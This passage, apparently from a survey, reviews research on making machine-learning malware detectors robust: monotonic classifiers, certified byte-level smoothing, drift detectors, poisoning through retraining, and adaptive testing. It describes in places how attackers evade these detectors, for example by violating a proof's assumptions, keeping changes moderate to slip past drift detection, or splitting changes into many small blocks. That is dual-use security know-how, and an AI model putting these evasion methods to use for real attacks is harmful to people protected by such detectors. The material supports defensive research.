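None of the five attacks evaded a monotonic version, while the strongest succeeded at least 96.5 per cent of the time against the ordinary versions. MalSets still lost a fifth of its F1 but ended up slightly ahead of an undefended DeepDrebin. All the scores are low, partly because an app counted as malware if as few as two antivirus products had flagged it.

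Much of the improvement came from using every string. A monotonic detector can't flag malware without also flagging any harmless app that contains all the same features. Herzog and colleagues report this overlap for 32 per cent of the malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, and for 3 per cent when it used every string.

The guarantee covers additions of any size, even by an attacker who knows every parameter, as long as all the original features remain visible to the detector. Herzog and colleagues leave removal and obfuscation out of scope. DroidBreaker uses both, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

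### Features that an attacker can only increase

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, set out what such a proof needs. The defender first lists the changes that an attacker can make. Write P ≤ P′ if those changes can turn program P into program P′. If none of the changes can lower any feature, then

P ≤ P′ implies φ(P) ≤ φ(P′)

where φ again turns a program into features. If the classifier g is also monotonic, then g(φ(P)) ≤ g(φ(P′)), and a program that the detector flagged before the changes stays flagged after them.

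They also prove the converse, that any detector resistant to all the listed changes can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier on suitably transformed features. In principle, then, such a detector loses no accuracy by being monotonic, and the difficulty is finding the right features.

Many common features fail the first condition. A byte value's share of a file falls when the attacker adds other bytes, which rules out the byte counts in the EMBER features if the detector expresses them as proportions. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features that are hard to reduce automatically, including the numbers of sections and imported functions and signs of tampering such as a missing signature.

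They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. To measure resistance, they ran eight automatic attacks on 200 malware samples, with a limit of one minute per attack.

| Decision-tree model | Detection | Malware that resisted every attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| EMBER features | 97.5% | 75.0% |
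| The 40 features | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| The 40 features, monotonic | 76.2% | 100% |

Choosing better features produced nearly all of the measured resistance and lowered detection by about five points. Adding the proof lowered detection by another 16 points. Whether the proof is worth that loss depends on how the middle model would do against an attacker who had more than a minute, which the test didn't measure.

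The proof assumes an attacker who has no source code and can't reduce any of the 40 features. That may describe someone who rents finished malware from its author. But the author can rewrite the program to import fewer functions, and packing can hide part of a program's content.

A second method, ERDALT, learns suitable features from examples of attacks. For example, an attacker might replace calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to a near-equivalent. The count for each function changes but their sum stays the same, so ERDALT can learn to use the sum. With 1,033 attack examples, it reached 93.0 per cent on detection and resisted attacks 96.0 per cent of the time. Its guarantee holds only if the training examples include every kind of change the attacker can make. Adversarial training on the same examples did about as well, with no loss of detection.

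### Guarantees for a limited number of changed bytes

Researchers have adapted a method called randomised smoothing for detectors that read a file's raw bytes. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) makes many copies of a file and randomly deletes each byte in each copy with probability p, which might be 99.5 per cent. A network trained on files with bytes deleted this way classifies every copy, and the majority result is used for the original file.

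A changed byte can affect only the copies in which it survives. If an attacker replaces r bytes, all of them disappear from a share pʳ of the copies, and those copies vote as before. So if a share μ of the copies originally voted "malicious", the verdict is safe as long as

μ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 1/2

With p at 99.5 per cent, this allows up to 138 changed bytes if the vote is unanimous and 101 if the majority is 90 per cent. Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for any mix of inserted, deleted and replaced bytes, anywhere in the file, even if the attacker knows everything about the detector. The detector samples copies instead of trying every possible deletion, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

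On one collection of Windows files, 91 per cent of the test files received a correct verdict that no change of up to 128 bytes could alter, but accuracy on unaltered files fell from 98.9 to 96.5 per cent. Deleting 99.9 per cent of the bytes raised the typical guarantee from 137 to 688 bytes but cut accuracy to 83.7 per cent. On a second collection, achieving a guarantee of only 68 bytes cut accuracy from 98.9 to 86.9 per cent.

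The typical guarantee covered changes of only 137 bytes, about 0.06 per cent of a file, while many attacks insert thousands of bytes. A related method masks random bytes with a blank marker instead of deleting them. Its guarantee covers only attacks that replace bytes, so it does not hold if an attacker inserts even one.

Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, designed a guarantee for large blocks of added content. Their detector cuts a file into chunks, classifies each chunk separately and takes a majority vote. A block of s bytes can touch at most

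Δ = ⌈s/z⌉ + 1

chunks, where z is the chunk size and the brackets mean rounding up. If the block overwrites existing content, each affected chunk can switch sides, so the malicious votes must lead by at least 2Δ. If the block is new content, it only adds votes, and a lead of Δ is enough. The detector first pads each section of the program to a whole number of chunks, so that an insertion doesn't shift everything after it.

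In a file of 100 chunks of 512 bytes each, with 80 votes for malicious and 20 for benign, the lead of 60 protects the verdict against any single overwritten block of up to 14,848 bytes, or any single inserted block of up to 30,208 bytes. But the guarantee counts each separate block as affecting at least two chunks, so sixteen overwritten blocks of two bytes each, 32 bytes in all, are enough to void it.

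In tests on files of up to one megabyte, this detector gave a correct and guaranteed verdict on 93.5 per cent of files when an attacker could overwrite a block a tenth of the file's size. The share fell to zero when the attacker could overwrite a block half the file's size or insert one as large as the file itself. The defence typically lowered accuracy on unaltered files by about two percentage points.

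Gibert and colleagues also compared the two methods under an attack that placed up to 10,000 bytes at the end of the file and in unused gaps. The chunk-based version of the MalConv network caught 95.8 per cent of the malware, the undefended version 85.0 per cent, and the version that deletes bytes at random 73.8 per cent. A certified detector can therefore be easier to fool than an ordinary one when an attack falls outside the range its guarantee covers.

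Certified detectors did no better in *EXE-Bench*, a broader comparison by Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026). They trained 30 Windows detectors on the same files and averaged four scores: performance on similar files, performance on files from later years, resistance to attack, and speed. An uncertified decision-tree model that uses the EMBER features scored highest, at 0.86. The best certified detector scored 0.80, and the certified detectors that delete or mask bytes at random ranked worst as a group.

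Much of that is due to speed. Deleting bytes raised MalConv's average time per file from about 0.02 to 1.7 seconds on an ordinary processor, judging by the published scores, because the network has to classify many copies of each file. MalConv's resistance score also fell slightly, from 0.18 to 0.14. The certified detectors were too slow to attack directly, so Ponte and colleagues tested them only with adversarial inputs made against other models, which should have been easier to resist.

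*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) also applies the idea, but to a program's features instead of its bytes. It groups the features, masks some of the groups and adds noise. The aim is to resist malware that rewrites its own code.

### Setting aside unfamiliar inputs

A drift detector runs beside the classifier and sets aside inputs that look unlike the training data, so that a person can examine them. It is mainly meant to handle concept drift, but it might also catch an adversarial input in a blind spot. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested whether an attacker could get past a neural-network classifier and a drift detector at once. They paired the classifier with two drift detectors in turn, CADE and Transcendent.

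CADE trains a second network to compress each feature list into a few numbers, keeping files of the same class close together and the two classes apart. It then compares a new file's distance from the centre of each class with the typical distance for that class. A file whose distance is unusual for both classes counts as drifting.

Transcendent counts the training examples that are at least as unusual as the new file. If the classifier calls a file benign, and 20 of 1,000 benign examples are at least as unusual, the file's credibility is 0.02. Transcendent multiplies this by a second number, which is high when the file doesn't resemble the other class, and marks the file as drifting if the product is low.

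In the tests, an analyst examined the 500 most unusual files from a month, a heavy workload that covered 8 per cent of the Windows files and 12 per cent of the Android apps. The attacker succeeded only if the classifier labelled the malware benign and the malware was not among those 500 files. The attacker knew a tenth of the training data, trained substitute models on it, and looked for a single change that would disguise any malware. The change could only increase feature values, and in the Windows data it could alter only 17 of the 2,381 features.

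The attack's success rate on Windows malware rose from 77.7 to 100 per cent against the classifier alone as the permitted change grew. With CADE in place, the success rate could fall once the change became large, because the altered malware no longer resembled either class. An attacker therefore has to keep the change moderate, which makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

Transcendent did less to stop large changes. It measures similarity by distance from the boundary between the classes, so malware moved far to the benign side looks like a very typical benign file, even if no real benign file is near it. Transcendent was much easier to evade when it worked from the classifier's last layer than when it used a separate network like CADE's.

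A determined attacker would probably do better than these tests suggest, because Yang and colleagues aimed each change at a substitute for either the classifier or CADE's network, never both. On the other hand, they altered feature lists rather than building working programs.

Drift detection can also help an attacker get files into the training data, because companies often retrain on the files it selects. In a poisoning test, the attacker added the disguise to 1,000 harmless Windows files, which entered the training data with correct labels. The attack's success rate against the classifier alone then rose from 77.7 to 85.5 per cent for the smallest permitted change.

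### Does resisting attacks help with distribution shift?

McFadden and colleagues followed the same Android detectors for three years to test whether either kind of remedy would also solve the problem the other was meant to address. Monthly retraining used 400 newly labelled apps.

| Detector | Average F1 | Evasion by REPLICANT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never updated | 0.267 | 99.9% |
| Retrained monthly on new apps | 0.498 | 98.2% |
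| Adversarial training once, at the start | 0.295 | 0.1% |
| The same, then monthly retraining on new apps | 0.479 | 19.4% |
| The same, then monthly retraining on new apps and new attacks | 0.490 | 0.6% |

Retraining on new apps nearly doubled F1 but did almost nothing against the attack. Adversarial training gave strong protection but barely improved F1, and ordinary retraining afterwards removed some of that protection. A company that wants both benefits has to keep doing both kinds of training. The very low evasion rates overstate the protection, because REPLICANT learned its strategy at the start of the period and never adapted. In the earlier test, a fresh attacker evaded the hardened detectors 9.9 per cent of the time.

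Retraining can help against an attack if the samples that analysts label include the attacked ones. When Herzog and colleagues disguised every malicious app before it reached the detector, monthly retraining cut the evasion rate against one detector from 100 to 26 per cent. The same retraining did not help DREBIN, which still missed every disguised app.

Better features sometimes help a detector both classify later files and resist attack. The EMBER decision-tree model scored highest on both in Ponte and colleagues' comparison. Reading new strings raised the F1 of the ordinary version of MalSets from 0.429 to 0.481 and made most attacks on it less effective. But Zaro and Hakim and colleagues found no link between the two abilities in network detectors, so a buyer shouldn't take good results on one as evidence about the other.

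### Measures outside the model

A service can limit how often users can query its detector. The black-box form of REPLICANT uses only the target's verdicts and practice on a substitute detector. Across all combinations of substitute and target, it evaded detection 78.8 per cent of the time within 20 queries. When the researchers instead submitted finished adversarial inputs made against the substitute, 43.3 per cent evaded detection. A strict limit would therefore stop many attacks but far from all, and an attacker may be able to spread queries over several accounts. A limit also inconveniences customers with many files to scan, and it can't protect a product that attackers run on their own computers.

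Keeping the parameters secret has a similar effect. REPLICANT had no access to the target's parameters, yet it succeeded 96.6 per cent of the time when its substitute model had the same design and features as the target, and 73.0 per cent when the design, features and training period all differed. Gmail's secret key works better because it also changes the model's input.

Adding a second, independent signal can help more. If two detectors each miss 10 per cent of attacks, and their misses are unrelated, only 1 per cent get past both. But an attacker looks for inputs that fool both, and detectors that share data or features tend to fail together, as Transcendent did when it used the classifier's own layer. Signals from different sources, such as a file's digital signature, the program's behaviour and the history of the sender's account, are safer because changing one needn't change the others.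 If each detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless cases, acting on either alert can flag up to 0.2 per cent. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms, but then the attacker has to fool only one.

For payments, the strongest independent signal may be a phone call to the supplier to confirm new bank details. An intruder in the supplier's mailbox can't answer that phone, however convincing their email is. The check doesn't depend on a model's score, so the attacker can't get past it by optimising the email against a model. But the call delays payments, and it fails if the employee uses a number from the fraudulent message or if the supplier's staff are involved in the fraud.

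### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Many defences looked strong until someone deliberately attacked them. Huang and colleagues recall that new attacks broke six of nine defences accepted for a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, months before it took place. Researchers circumvented another thirteen soon afterwards.

A defence nearly always does well against attacks that weren't designed for it. The detectors hardened with Pierazzi and colleagues' attack let through 35.6 per cent of that attack's malware and 62.4 per cent of REPLICANT's, so a developer who tested only against Pierazzi and colleagues' attack would have greatly underestimated the risk. An informed tester assumes that the attacker has read about the defence and adapted the search to it. For example, a search against a drift detector should both lower the classifier's score and keep the file looking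 typical.

Herzog and colleagues worked out exactly how much each of 7,694 code fragments would change MalSets' score, so the white-box attack needed only about a thousandth of the computation it needs on an ordinary neural network. The attack still never succeeded, as expected from the proof.

Even a proof needs this kind of scrutiny, because the detector a company installs may differ from the one the proof covers. Gibert and colleagues describe a version of MalConv, released for a public contest, that was supposed to be monotonic but had a faulty output layer. The layer compared a malicious score with a benign one, and added content could still raise the benign score faster than the malicious one. Herzog and colleagues found a similar problem when they restricted only the last layer of DeepDrebin. The earlier layers could still subtract evidence, and the white-box attack succeeded every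 time.

If the detector does match its proof, an informed attacker will try to violate the proof's assumptions. The attacker can hide a suspicious feature from a monotonic detector instead of adding harmless ones, or change 10,000 bytes when the guarantee only covers changes of up to 137.
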